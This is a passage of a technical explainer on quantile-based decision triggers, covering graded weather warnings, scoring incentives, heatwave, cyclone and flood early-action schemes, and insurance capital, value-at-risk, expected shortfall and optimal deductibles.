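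However, curves often cross. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulate 10,000 products and ask forecasters for the 0.9 quantile of each product's lifetime in months. One forecaster, the optimist, systematically overestimates the lifetimes, and another, the pessimist, underestimates them. The optimist does better for thresholds up to about 6 months, and the pessimist does better beyond 7. The optimist's forecasts are never below 6.9 months, so at any lower threshold he always predicts that the product will outlast it. He is sometimes wrong, but at the 0.9 level the penalty for a false alarm is only a ninth of the penalty for a miss. Up to 6 months, the area under the optimist's curve is 0.096, against 0.126 for the pessimist. Up to 12 months, the optimist's area is 0.509 and the pessimist's is 0.311, so a buyer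 choosing between the two forecasts has to know which thresholds matter.

With real data, a gap between two curves may be due to chance. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which uses Murphy diagrams to check insurance premiums, also warns that noise in the outcomes distorts the diagrams. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* adds 95% confidence bands, but these apply to each threshold separately. Yen and Yen (2018), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles*, propose a test that covers all thresholds together. Its null hypothesis is that a benchmark forecast is at least as good as a competitor under every elementary loss. They apply it to daily value-at-risk for the S&P 500 share index and conclude that models which update the quantile directly from its own past values do at least as well as two simpler methods. Failing to reject the null hypothesis does not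 prove dominance, though, because a real difference may go undetected in a short record.

### Changing the scale of a trigger

Suppose the warehouse's insurer wants the trigger stated as damage to the village instead of river flow. Damage in millions is (flow/100)³, so the threshold of 180 units becomes 5.83 million and the 0.9 quantile becomes 6.84 million. The quantile is still above the threshold, so the owner still moves the stock. For the second warehouse, the threshold of 200 units becomes 8 million, which is above the quantile, so the owner still waits.

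This works for every strictly increasing function h. By equivariance, h(q) is the α-quantile of h(Y), and h(q) > h(t) exactly when q > t. The trigger fires on the same occasions on both scales, as long as the user converts both the forecast and the threshold. α stays the same because the costs C and L do not change.

A trigger that uses the mean can fail this test. The mean flow of 113.3 units is below the threshold of 120, so the trigger does not fire. On the damage scale, the same threshold is 1.73 million and the mean damage is 3.08 million, so the trigger fires.

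If h has a flat stretch, some triggers have no equivalent on the new scale. A turbine produces the same power at 21 metres per second as at 23, so nobody can restate "wind above 22" in terms of power.

Switching to a scale that decreases as the original variable increases reverses the inequality and changes the quantile level from 1 − C/L to C/L. Suppose the clearance under a bridge, in metres, is 8 − flow/50. A flow above 180 units is then the same event as a clearance below 4.4 metres. If C/L is 0.1, the user should act, because the 0.1 quantile of the clearance is 4.2 metres, which is below 4.4. A user with the same ratio but a flow threshold of 200, which corresponds to a clearance of 4.0 metres, should wait, because 4.2 is above 4.0.

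Many hazards are already measured on such a scale. Ice forms on a wet road when its surface temperature falls below zero, so a council with the gritting ratio of 0.125 should send out its lorries when the 0.125 quantile of that temperature is below zero. If it used the 0.875 quantile by mistake, it would wait until the probability of frost exceeded 87.5%.

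## How do warning services and early-aid schemes set their triggers?

The warehouse owner chose a trigger for one building using one set of costs. A weather service sends the same warning to thousands of people whose costs differ, and it usually chooses among several grades of warning. An aid agency that pays out before a flood has to agree on its trigger in advance with governments and other agencies.

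### Graded warnings with a single level

Taggart and colleagues used the quantile rule to build a framework for graded warnings. A service that uses the framework chooses the thresholds between its categories, a weight for each threshold, and one level α. Missing a threshold with weight w carries a penalty of αw, and a false alarm at that threshold carries a penalty of (1 − α)w. The total penalty sums these amounts over every threshold between the forecast category and the observed one.

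Their example is a marine wind service with thresholds at 25, 34 and 48 knots. These separate no warning, a strong wind warning, a gale warning and a storm warning. The top threshold has weight 2, the other two have weight 1, and α is 0.7. The penalties are then:

| Forecast | No warning conditions observed | Strong wind observed | Gale observed | Storm observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
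| Strong wind | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Gale | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Storm | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

A storm that arrives without a warning counts as a miss at all three thresholds, for a penalty of 0.7 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 2.8. A storm warning on a day when the wind stays below 25 knots counts as a false alarm at all three, for a penalty of 0.3 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 1.2.

The only instruction to forecasters is to forecast the category that contains the α-quantile. This is the most severe category that has a probability of more than 1 − α, here 30%, of being reached or exceeded. Suppose the probabilities are 20% for no warning, 35% for strong wind, 30% for a gale and 15% for a storm. The chance of a gale or worse is 45% and the chance of a storm is 15%, so the forecaster issues a gale warning. The expected penalty is 0.435 for a gale warning, 0.585 for a strong wind warning (the most likely category),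 0.735 for a storm warning and 1.085 for no warning.

The instruction is optimal because the penalty is a generalised piecewise linear loss in which g is a step function that rises by w at each threshold. In cost-loss terms, the user takes another protective action at each threshold, and every action has the same cost-loss ratio, 0.3, although some involve more money than others.

The weights, like any choice of g, affect comparisons between forecasters but not which warning is best. Even if the service raised the weight of the storm threshold from 2 to 20, the forecaster should still issue the gale warning. Storms are rare, so with equal weights a forecaster who handles them badly could still have a good average score. If the service can't estimate the costs directly, Taggart and colleagues suggest weighting each threshold by one divided by the long-run frequency of exceeding it.

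A service might prefer a higher level α for its more dangerous categories because it considers missing a storm worse, relative to a false alarm, than missing a strong wind. Taggart and colleagues advise public services against this. In their example, the outcome is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the thresholds are 0 and 2, with levels of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The 0.1 quantile is below the lower threshold, which implies no warning, while the 0.9 quantile is above the upper threshold, which implies the highest warning. The middle category has a 68% chance of being right, but its expected penalty is 0.29, against 0.23 for either of the others. A service that needs two levels can issue two separate warnings.

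### Scores that move the trigger

Forecasters will keep to a fixed trigger only if their performance score rewards them for it, and many common scores don't. The critical success index, which dates from 1884, divides the number of hits by the total number of hits, misses and false alarms. It is popular for rare events because it ignores the many days with no warning and no event.

Suppose a forecaster has h hits so far among N hits, misses and false alarms, and now faces an event with probability p. A warning adds one to N whatever happens, and adds a hit with probability p, so the expected index is (h + p)/(N + 1). Silence adds a miss with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, so the expected index is p × h/(N + 1) + (1 − p) × h/N. The warning gives the higher value when

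p/(1 − p) > h/N.

The right side is the forecaster's index so far. A forecaster with an index of 0.2 should therefore warn at any probability above 17%, and one with an index of 0.6 only above 37.5%. The worse forecaster warns more readily, although the public's costs are the same for both. Forecasts are also less skilful at longer lead times, so the index encourages early warnings on weaker evidence, although a service might prefer to be more certain before it warns early.

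Equitable scores give every constant forecast and every random forecast the same expected score. One of them, the Gerrity score, is a leading recommendation for graded forecasts. With only two categories, it equals the share of events that had a warning minus the share of non-events that had one. When events are rare, each hit adds a lot to the first share and each false alarm adds little to the second. The best strategy is to warn whenever the probability of an event exceeds its frequency in the sample.

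In the New South Wales rainfall record that Taggart and colleagues use, 524 of 78,713 cases exceeded 50 mm. A forecaster aiming for the best two-category Gerrity score would warn whenever the chance of such rain exceeded that sample frequency, 0.67%, compared with 25% in Taggart and colleagues' own example, where α = 0.75. The lower threshold would suit a user for whom a miss is 149 times as bad as a false alarm. The forecaster doesn't know the sample frequency until the end of the period, so they have to keep estimating it, and the threshold shifts with each new case. Taggart and colleagues accept that a shifting threshold can be right for some users, such as a department that loses any protection budget left unspent at the end of the year. They object to a service changing its threshold only because of the score it chose.

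Performance targets can have the same effect. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology aims each year to detect at least 70% of fire weather events while keeping false alarms to at most 40% of its fire weather warnings. If a region's forecasters have detected plenty of events by late in the year but issued too many false alarms, they can best meet the target by warning only when they are almost certain.

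Even with fixed penalties, counts of misses and false alarms are a poor guide to whether a service follows its chosen level. At the 50 mm threshold, the automated and official rainfall forecasts both used the 0.75 quantile, but the automated forecast issued 433 warnings and missed 296 events, while the official forecast issued 877 and missed 178. Their average penalties did not differ significantly. A reliable forecaster who warns when the chance of exceeding the threshold reaches 50% may also make more errors of one kind than the other. If outcomes are normally distributed and the threshold is above their average, the forecaster's medians vary less than the outcomes, so they exceed the threshold less often and misses outnumber false alarms.

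### Heatwave warnings in Australia

In *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts*, Loveday and Carroll (2024) applied the framework to the Bureau's heatwave forecasts for 90 districts over four warm seasons. The forecasts use an index that compares the average temperature over three days with the local climate and with the preceding 30 days. A value of 1 marks a severe heatwave and 3 an extreme one. The Bureau had specified equal penalties for misses and false alarms, so α is 0.5 and a warning should go out when the probability of reaching its threshold exceeds 50%. Loveday and Carroll gave the lower threshold a weight of 2 and the upper one a weight of 1, because the decision to warn at all matters more than the grade of the warning.

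Loveday and Carroll compared the Bureau's forecasts with a service that never warns. The Bureau's forecasts did better only up to two days ahead, although it issues warnings up to three days ahead. At lead times of one day or more, most of the penalty came from forecasting too much heat. Between two days and one day ahead, the Bureau lowered a district's category 1,027 times and raised it 173 times. By the day itself, it had dropped 42% of the heatwaves it had forecast two days ahead. Cancellations often came at the peak of the warm weather, which Loveday and Carroll think could reduce trust in the service.

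Whether a forecast scores better than never warning depends heavily on α. With one threshold and α = 0.5, its hits must outnumber its false alarms. With α = 0.75, it must have more than one hit for every three false alarms. Heatwaves kill more Australians than any other natural hazard, so a health department might well consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The same forecasts could then be useful to that department at longer lead times.

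Loveday and Carroll correct the bias with isotonic regression, which fits a nondecreasing curve from forecasts to outcomes. They minimise absolute error, so the curve estimates the median, which matches the chosen α. They also find that a district warning is usually biased even if the forecast for each grid square is perfectly reliable. The Bureau takes the 0.905 quantile across the squares of a district, so a category counts if it covers at least 9.5% of the area. Suppose every square has the same median forecast. The forecast map is then flat, and its 0.905 quantile is that median. On the day, some squares will be hotter than others, so the observed 0.905 quantile will usually be higher. This effect would make the forecasts too low, so it cannot explain why the Bureau's forecasts are too hot. Loveday and Carroll suggest this happens because the service combines two different gridded temperature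 analyses.

### When should a naval base evacuate?

The Bureau chose its level for a general public. A naval base can calculate one for each action. LiveCyc, a system from the catastrophe modelling company Reask, takes an official tropical cyclone forecast and simulates 1,000 versions of the wind on a one-kilometre grid. The study behind it appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society*. Artemis' *Reask study shows how pre-landfall parametric triggers fund pre-storm protective actions* gives the main results, including two illustrative scenarios based on published figures for naval bases:

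| Action | Act when the chance of more than 60 knots exceeds | Quantile to compare with 60 knots | Miss relative to false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate non-essential staff | 8% | 0.92 | 11.5 to 1 |
| Send ships to sea | 33% | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |

The base should evacuate staff if more than 80 of the 1,000 simulations have winds above 60 knots, and also send its ships out if more than 330 do. A single "hurricane alert" would be wrong for at least one of these actions whenever the probability of such winds is between 8% and 33%.

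These triggers require accurate upper quantiles. The researchers reconstructed the forecasts LiveCyc would have made before 16 major US landfalls between 2017 and 2024, and compared them with 1,840 measured gusts. At 30 to 48 hours before landfall, 87% of the gusts fell inside the 90% interval. That is close to the target, but it doesn't show how many gusts were above the interval and how many were below. If the interval runs from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile and all the extra misses were on the high side, 8% of gusts exceeded the 0.95 quantile instead of the expected 5%.

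The test also has fewer than 1,840 independent cases, because gusts from the same storm share errors in track and intensity. All 16 storms made landfall, but a base gets most of its false alarms from storms that turn away or weaken. A fair test of the 8% trigger would have to include storms that threatened the coast and missed it.

Reask proposes using the same threshold to trigger an insurance payment that covers the cost of the protective action. The base would receive the money whenever it had to act, even if the storm later turned away. Storm damage would need a second payment, based on the wind that occurred.

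The costs in such calculations are still open to revision. Military bases set their readiness levels by the probability of 50-knot winds, as *Comprehensive Economic Value of Skilled Tropical Cyclone Conditions of Readiness* (Gulati and Sampson, 2024) explains. *Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites* (Gulati, Sampson and colleagues, 2026) extends the cost-loss model for these bases to include injuries, evacuations and the long-term loss of trust after bad forecasts. *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), a summary from Gulati's university, FIU, puts the average cost of an injury at $133,066. Compared with a forecast that has no skill, a skilled one saves about $200,000 per storm at a small base and more than $70 million at a large one. Including injuries raises the cost of a miss and so lowers the probability at which a base should act, while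 including the cost of needless evacuations raises that probability.

### Aid before the flood in Bangladesh

The Bangladesh Red Crescent Society began work in 2015 on a scheme to release aid before monsoon floods. The UN humanitarian office, OCHA, added its own in 2020, with money from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, describes a trigger with two stages at Bahadurabad, a gauging station on the Jamuna river:

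| Stage | Lead time | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 10 days | More than 50% chance, over three days, that the flow exceeds 100,000 cubic metres per second, a 1-in-5-year level |
| Action | 5 days | The national forecast puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level |

The scheme triggered on 4 July 2020, when forecasts showed severe flooding from 18 July. The fund began allocating money within four hours, and more than 220,000 people had received help by the time the water reached life-threatening levels. OCHA activated the scheme again in 2024, according to its *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025).

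The first stage requires a 50% probability, so it is a trigger on the median forecast flow. Its return period also defines a quantile, since a 1-in-5-year flow is the 0.8 quantile of the year's highest flow. This 1-in-5-year level comes from GloFAS, the global flood model behind the ten-day forecast, and the model evidently overestimates flows. In Hassan's figures for the station, a flow of 98,600 cubic metres per second already has a return period of 50 years. The trigger is still usable because of equivariance. If the model's flow is an increasing function of the real one, the model's 1-in-5-year flow corresponds to the river's. If the agencies had compared the model's forecast with a level from the river's own records, they would have triggered far too often or too rarely.

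The second stage's trigger implies a quantile, even though the national forecast is a single number. The 1-in-10-year level is 1.0 metre above the danger level. Hassan explains that the scheme set its trigger 15 centimetres lower because the five-day forecast is wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres on average. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, a forecast of exactly 0.85 metres above the danger level leaves a chance of roughly 20% to 35% that the water reaches the 1-in-10-year level. The scheme therefore acts on a quantile between about 0.65 and 0.8.

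Hassan also tests the two stages against simulated activations since 1987. Both stages triggered in 1988 and 2019, only the readiness stage in 1995, 2003 and 2004, and only the action stage in 2013, 2016 and 2017. So two of the five readiness alerts were followed by action, and two of the five actions had a readiness alert before them. Eight episodes are too few to estimate either rate well. The fund still pays if the action stage triggers alone, but the agencies lose five days of preparation.

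### Calculated or negotiated?

The water levels in the Bangladesh trigger are based on evidence of harm. Surveyors measured the heights of yards, toilets, wells and floors, and residents explained that they leave home when water covers the floor, at about 1.0 metre above the danger level. Hassan's account of the trigger gives no comparable basis for the 50%. Hassan asks how often the agencies would act in vain, and describes the acceptable trade-off between the frequency and accuracy of readiness alerts as one of the main remaining challenges.

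Under the cost-loss model, a 50% trigger is right if getting ready costs half of what the extra days save. If getting ready costs much less, the agencies should accept a lower probability and more false alarms. A limited fund may have reason to require a higher probability before it pays out, because money spent on a flood that never comes is not available for the next one. But poor households can still use the cash if the flood does not arrive, so a false alarm wastes only part of it.

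The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering anticipatory action for floods in Nepal* describes a trigger that requires a government alert and either a 70% chance, three days ahead, of exceeding a 1-in-2-year flow or a river above its danger level. The centre based the thresholds on the accuracy of past forecasts. As a cost-loss ratio, 70% would mean that a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a miss, and it seems unlikely that anyone involved believes this. The high threshold may instead reflect doubt about the forecast, which recalibration would address more directly. According to *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?*, the UN coordinator's office can also pause an activation in Nepal on the basis of other information.

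Agreement between institutions also takes time. The Bangladesh Red Crescent is extending its flood scheme to a second river basin, but the revision has to align thresholds and pass a consensus-based review by the national weather and water agencies. It therefore asked to keep its existing protocol until 31 October 2026, according to IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. Evidence from both countries suggests that agencies derive the size of the flood from likely harm and past records, then negotiate the probability. *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (UN Bangladesh, 2026) counts 24 schemes and more than $36 million on standby, so it would be worth at least calculating the cost ratio that each agreed probability implies.

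### Different users and lost trust

If a service issues a public warning when the probability reaches 25%, not all users who rely on it will be well served. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 will be unprotected when the probability is between 10% and 25%, and a user with a ratio of 0.4 will protect too often. The service can help both by publishing the probability or several quantiles alongside the warning.

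The best forecasting system can also depend on the user. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) compares physics-based and AI forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI system, AIFS, gives fewer false alarms and is better for users with high protection costs, while the physics-based system is better for users whose protection is cheap relative to their losses.

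False alarms can also make people less likely to respond next time. If each one adds a cost T in lost trust, the best trigger changes from p > C/L to

p > (C + T)/(L + T).

For the warehouse, with C = 10,000 and L = 100,000, a trust cost of 10,000 per false alarm would raise the trigger from 10% to 18% and lower the quantile level from 0.90 to 0.82. Misses also damage trust, and if each miss adds a trust cost of 90,000, the trigger returns to 10%. Taggart and colleagues cite a 2015 study by LeClerc and Joslyn in which false alarms reduced trust only moderately, and well-explained probabilities had a stronger positive effect.

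Withdrawing a warning may be worse for trust than never issuing it. Taggart and colleagues use the New South Wales rainfall data to find the best quantile level for warnings issued two days ahead, given that warnings issued the next day will use the 0.75 quantile. They penalise a withdrawn warning 15 times as heavily as one first issued the next day. The best level for the early warnings is then 0.65 for the automated forecast and 0.60 for the official one, so an early warning needs a probability of 35% or 40%, respectively, instead of 25%.

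All these calculations use a fixed loss of trust per error. Olivetti and colleagues instead let trust decline as false alarms accumulate. The loss from the next false alarm then depends on how many came before it, so the best level changes over time even though L and C stay the same.

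## How do quantiles set reserves, deductibles and layers of cover?

A warning service uses a quantile to decide whether to act, while an insurer uses one to decide on an amount of money. Suppose that the town's flood loss next year, in units of money, has the distribution used so far for the peak flow: lognormal, with a median of 100 and a mean of 113.3. The treasurer has to choose how much to hold in reserve, or how large a deductible to accept on an insurance policy. In both cases the treasurer minimises a cost of the form

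x + k × E[(Y − x)⁺],

where (Y − x)⁺ is the part of the loss above x (zero if the loss is below x) and E[ ] is its average over the predictive distribution.

This is the pump problem with a rent of 1 per unit and damage of k per missing unit, so the best x is the quantile at level 1 − 1/k. Reserves and deductibles differ only in where k comes from.

### How much to hold in reserve

Suppose each unit in the reserve costs 0.05 a year, because the money could earn more elsewhere, and each unit of loss beyond the reserve costs 1. The expected cost of holding x is

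0.05x + E[(Y − x)⁺] = 0.05 × (x + 20 × E[(Y − x)⁺]).

Here k is 20, so the best reserve is the 0.95 quantile, 227.6. The expected cost is then 14.3 a year, made up of 11.4 for holding the reserve and 2.9 for the average uncovered loss.

Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, prove the general result for solvency capital, the buffer that a regulator makes an insurer hold in case claims exceed premiums and provisions. If a unit of capital costs ε, with ε between 0 and 1, the 1 − ε quantile of the loss is the amount of capital that minimises the average uncovered loss plus the cost of capital. They interpret ε as the extra return investors demand for tying up their money, or less if the regulator gives that burden less weight. They also stress that the average uncovered loss, not the quantile, measures the risk.

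Insurers in the European Union and the UK hold capital against a 1-in-200 event over one year (Aboagye, Asimit and colleagues, 2024, *A Revisit of the Optimal Excess-of-Loss Contract*). That is the 0.995 quantile, which for the town would be 362.5. It corresponds to k = 200, so if capital costs 5% a year, the rule is optimal when each unit of uncovered loss costs 10. A regulator could defend a figure well above 1 because an unpaid claim can ruin a policyholder, but we can't tell from the rule whether anyone made that calculation.

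### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

In finance and insurance, the value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of the loss. If several values qualify, the usual convention takes the smallest. The town's 95% VaR is therefore 227.6. Expected shortfall at level α is the average of the VaRs at all levels from α up to 1:

ES_α = (1/(1 − α)) × ∫ from α to 1 of VaR_u du.

If F is continuous, this equals the average of the losses above VaR. For the town it is 285.9 at the 95% level.

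When F jumps, "the average loss beyond VaR" is ambiguous. The low-lying road floods on 2 days next week with probability 0.1 and on 3 days with probability 0.1, so the 85% VaR is 2 days. The outcomes above 2 days average 3 days and have probability 0.1, while those at or above 2 days average 2.5 days and have probability 0.2. Neither group is the worst 15%. Expected shortfall averages over exactly that 15%, using all of the 3-day probability and half of the 2-day probability, which gives (0.1 × 3 + 0.05 × 2)/0.15 = 2.67 days.

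Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe this as splitting the atom of probability at VaR. Their "conditional value-at-risk" is another name for expected shortfall, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. Splitting the atom also ensures that expected shortfall never jumps when the level changes slightly. If the level rises from 0.90 to 0.91, the road's VaR jumps from 2 days to 3, while its expected shortfall stays at 3.

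### The minimisation formula

The reserve problem also gives a way to calculate expected shortfall:

ES_α = the minimum over x of { x + E[(Y − x)⁺]/(1 − α) }.

This expression is the cost introduced at the start, with k = 1/(1 − α), so its minimisers are the α-quantiles. At an α-quantile q, E[(Y − q)⁺]/(1 − α) is the average amount by which the worst 1 − α share of losses exceeds q. Adding q gives the average of those losses. For the town at the 95% level, the expression is 302.5 at x = 189.8, 285.9 at x = 227.6 and 289.8 at x = 250.

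Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) introduced the formula in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* to help investors choose portfolios. It lets an investor find the portfolio with the lowest expected shortfall without first calculating the VaR of every candidate. The investor minimises over the portfolio and x together, which yields the best portfolio and its VaR in one calculation. If the investor uses a finite set of scenarios and the loss in each is linear in the holdings, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve at large scale. Another portfolio may have a lower VaR, because the calculation minimises expected shortfall.

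*The Scope of Multicalibration* (2023) uses the term "Bayes pair" for a summary that minimises an expected loss together with the minimum it attains. VaR and expected shortfall are such a pair for a rescaled linear loss, as the mean and variance are for squared error. Expected shortfall is not elicitable on its own, but a forecaster who also reports VaR gives an evaluator enough to check it. If both figures are right, the average of

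(Y − VaR)⁺ / ((1 − α) × (ES − VaR))

is 1. If VaR is right and the average stays above 1, the reported expected shortfall is too low. This matters to banks because the Basel Committee, which writes international guidelines for bank regulation, has replaced VaR with expected shortfall in its rules on market risk. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, work out how many observations a check of this kind needs. At the 95% level, about 19 observations in 20 contribute only zero, so short records say little.

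### Should capital be VaR or expected shortfall?

By the formula, the minimum cost in the reserve problem is ε × ES. For the town this is 0.05 × 285.9 = 14.3, the figure found earlier. Expected shortfall therefore measures the cost that remains when the treasurer holds the best reserve, which is VaR. If the town held the expected shortfall of 285.9 instead of the VaR of 227.6, it would pay 15.4 a year, about 8% more.

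A regulator may still prefer expected shortfall because it is subadditive, meaning the figure for two merged portfolios never exceeds the sum of their separate figures. VaR is not always subadditive. However, Dhaene and colleagues show that subadditive capital can leave larger losses uncovered after a merger. In their example, two insurers each face a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1. The losses are equal whenever one exceeds 0.9, and independent otherwise. At the 85% level, each insurer's expected shortfall is 0.925, so before merging they hold 1.85 together. The merged insurer holds 1.80, and the average uncovered loss rises from 0.0056 to 0.0100.

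If capital costs 0.15 a unit, the merger still lowers the total of capital cost and uncovered loss, from 0.283 to 0.280. Dhaene and colleagues prove that a merger can never raise this total if the regulator sets capital at the 1 − ε quantile, or uses any subadditive rule that requires at least that much. With capital at the quantile, the total cannot rise because it equals ε × ES, and expected shortfall is subadditive. Whether a regulator should accept more uncovered loss for a lower total depends on who bears each part, since investors save on capital while policyholders bear the uncovered loss.

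### The deductible with the lowest VaR

Now suppose that the town buys insurance. It pays losses up to a deductible d, and the insurer pays the rest. The insurer charges the expected payout plus a loading ρ, so the town's total cost is

T = min(Y, d) + (1 + ρ) × E[(Y − d)⁺].

A higher deductible lowers the premium but leaves the town with more of the loss. In *Optimal Retention for a Stop-Loss Reinsurance Under the VaR and CTE Risk Measures*, Cai and Tan (2007) look for the deductible d that minimises the VaR of the premium plus the retained loss. Their buyer is an insurer that passes its losses above d to a reinsurer, but the calculation is the same.

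The premium is a fixed amount, so it simply adds to the VaR of min(Y, d). Because min(Y, d) is a nondecreasing, continuous function of Y, equivariance gives its VaR as min(q, d), where q is the VaR of the uninsured loss. For any deductible up to q, the VaR of the total cost is therefore

d + (1 + ρ) × E[(Y − d)⁺].

This is the cost from the start once more, with k = 1 + ρ. The best deductible satisfies

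P(Y > d) = 1/(1 + ρ).

With ρ = 0.25, the town should set its deductible at the 0.2 quantile of its loss, 65.7, which the loss exceeds with probability 0.8. The premium is 63.3, so the town never pays more than 128.9 in total. This maximum is also the 95% VaR of its total cost, compared with 227.6 without insurance.

### When no deductible is worth having

For a deductible above q, the VaR of the total cost is q plus the premium, which is worse than having no insurance. A deductible of 227.6 would give the town a VaR of 231.2, because the policy would pay only in years when losses exceed 227.6, and VaR does not depend on how large those losses are. As the deductible rises further, the premium shrinks and the VaR falls back towards 227.6. The buyer therefore has to compare the best deductible with having no cover.

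Cai and Tan assume that the loss has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution, apart from a possible jump at zero. They prove that an optimal positive deductible d* exists exactly when two conditions hold. At confidence level α, these are

1 − α < 1/(1 + ρ) < P(Y > 0)

and

VaR_α(Y) ≥ d* + (1 + ρ) × E[(Y − d*)⁺].

The town meets both conditions, since 0.05 < 0.8 < 1 and 227.6 is above 128.9. The second condition is guaranteed if full insurance, at (1 + ρ) times the mean loss, would cost no more than the uninsured VaR, which is quicker to check. Full insurance would cost the town 141.6.

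By the minimisation formula, d* plus its premium is the expected shortfall of the loss at level ρ/(1 + ρ). The second condition therefore compares an expected shortfall at one level with a VaR at another. For the town, this condition holds until the premium reaches about 7.2 times the expected payout. The best deductible is about 172 just below that price, but the town should buy no cover just above it.

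The condition fails narrowly in one of Cai and Tan's examples, where the loss is exponential with mean 1,000, the confidence level is 90% and ρ is 2.7. The candidate deductible of 1,308.3 plus the premium comes to 2,308.3, which is more than the uninsured VaR of 2,302.6. Boonen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal insurance design with Lambda-Value-at-Risk*, drop the continuity assumption and treat no cover as an infinite deductible, so the buyer always has a best choice. They also cover losses with an infinite mean, where the buyer goes without insurance because the premium would be infinite for any finite deductible.

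### Buyers with other aims

A buyer who minimises expected cost never wants this insurance. The average of T is

E[Y] + ρ × E[(Y − d)⁺],

which falls as d rises whenever ρ is positive and there is still some loss to insure. The policy with a deductible of 65.7 raises the town's average cost from 113.3 to 126.0. The deductible is a quantile because the buyer chose to minimise VaR, whereas the reserve is a quantile for a treasurer who simply minimises expected cost.

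A buyer who minimises expected shortfall at the same confidence level chooses the same deductible as the VaR buyer, but keeps buying insurance at higher prices. Without insurance, the town's 95% expected shortfall is 285.9. With the best deductible, the town's 95% expected shortfall equals the expected shortfall of the loss at level ρ/(1 + ρ). Expected shortfall rises with the level, so insurance reduces it as long as ρ/(1 + ρ) is below 0.95, or equivalently the loading ρ is below 19. In the exponential example, this buyer takes the deductible of 1,308.3 that the VaR buyer rejects.

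The confidence level affects whether the buyer wants insurance, but not the size of the deductible. A town chooses a deductible of 65.7 whether it cares about its 90% or its 99.5% VaR. Aboagye and colleagues find this counter-intuitive, since one might expect a more cautious buyer to keep less of the loss. They also object that the total cost can never exceed its own VaR, because the deductible caps it.

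They recommend excess-of-loss cover, which applies the deductible to each claim instead of the year's total. For N independent claims with the same distribution, they use a normal approximation to the total. The best deductible then satisfies

d − mean of min(X, d) = (√N × ρ/z) × standard deviation of min(X, d),

where X is a single claim and z is the standard normal quantile at the chosen confidence level. This deductible depends on the confidence level, and its probability of being exceeded is no longer fixed by the price alone. If N grows while ρ stays the same, the deductible grows without limit, because a large pool of independent claims needs less protection. Aboagye and colleagues also argue that insurers sell excess-of-loss cover more readily. A policy on the year's total costs too much for most buyers and cannot pay until every claim from that year has been settled, which may take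 many years.

Riskier losses can call for a lower or a higher deductible, depending on the loading ρ. Cai and Tan conclude from their examples that the deductible is generally lower. At ρ = 0.2, two exponential losses with a mean of 500 each give a deductible of 365.5 if they are independent and 182.3 if they are always equal. The deductible here is the 0.17 quantile of the total loss, and greater spread lowers a quantile that low. At ρ = 2.7, the relevant quantile is the 0.73 quantile, and the order reverses. An expected-shortfall buyer at the 90% level then chooses a deductible of about 1,293 for the independent losses and 1,308 for the equal ones.

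### From a deductible to a layer

Many policies also have an upper limit. A layer of cover starts paying when the loss reaches an attachment point a and stops increasing at an exhaustion point b, so it pays

min((Y − a)⁺, b − a).

We can divide a layer into slices one unit thick. A slice at height t pays only when the loss exceeds t, so its premium is about (1 + ρ) × P(Y > t). If t is below the uninsured VaR, the slice lowers the buyer's VaR by 1, before counting the premium, so it is worth buying when P(Y > t) is less than 1/(1 + ρ). Slices above the uninsured VaR add to the premium without lowering the VaR.

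The best layer for the town thus runs from 65.7 to 227.6. Boonen and colleagues credit Chi and Tan (2011) with proving that a capped layer is optimal for a VaR buyer among all contracts whose payout never falls as the loss rises and never grows faster than the loss. The next table compares the town's options when ρ is 0.25:

| Cover | Expected total cost | 95% VaR of total cost | 95% expected shortfall of total cost |
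|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113.3 | 227.6 | 285.9 |
| Everything above 65.7 | 126.0 | 128.9 | 128.9 |
| Layer from 65.7 to 227.6 | 125.2 | 125.3 | 183.5 |

Capping the policy saves 3.6 in premium, but the town then pays the part of any loss above 227.6. The town's expected shortfall rises by 55, so a buyer who cares about the size of the worst losses should keep the uncapped policy.

### Stating a layer in return periods

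Insurers often describe the ends of a layer by their return periods. The return period of a loss is one divided by the yearly probability of exceeding it, so the 1-in-T-year loss is the 1 − 1/T quantile. The town's layer attaches at the 1-in-1.25-year loss and is exhausted at the 1-in-20-year loss. Catastrophe layers start much higher. One running from the 1-in-10-year loss to the 1-in-50-year loss would cover the town's losses between 189.8 and 279.2.

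If years are independent, a 1-in-10-year loss has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of occurring at least once in ten years. The contract has to specify whether it covers the year's total loss or its largest single event, since these have different distributions and therefore different return periods.

A return period depends on the distribution assumed for the loss. If the logarithm of the town's loss has a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 0.5, a loss above 189.8 has a yearly probability of 14%, and the layer attaches at a 1-in-7-year loss. If the town and its insurer assume different distributions, they may disagree about the size of a 1-in-10-year loss, or about how often a layer with an agreed attachment point will pay.

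### What changes with the scale

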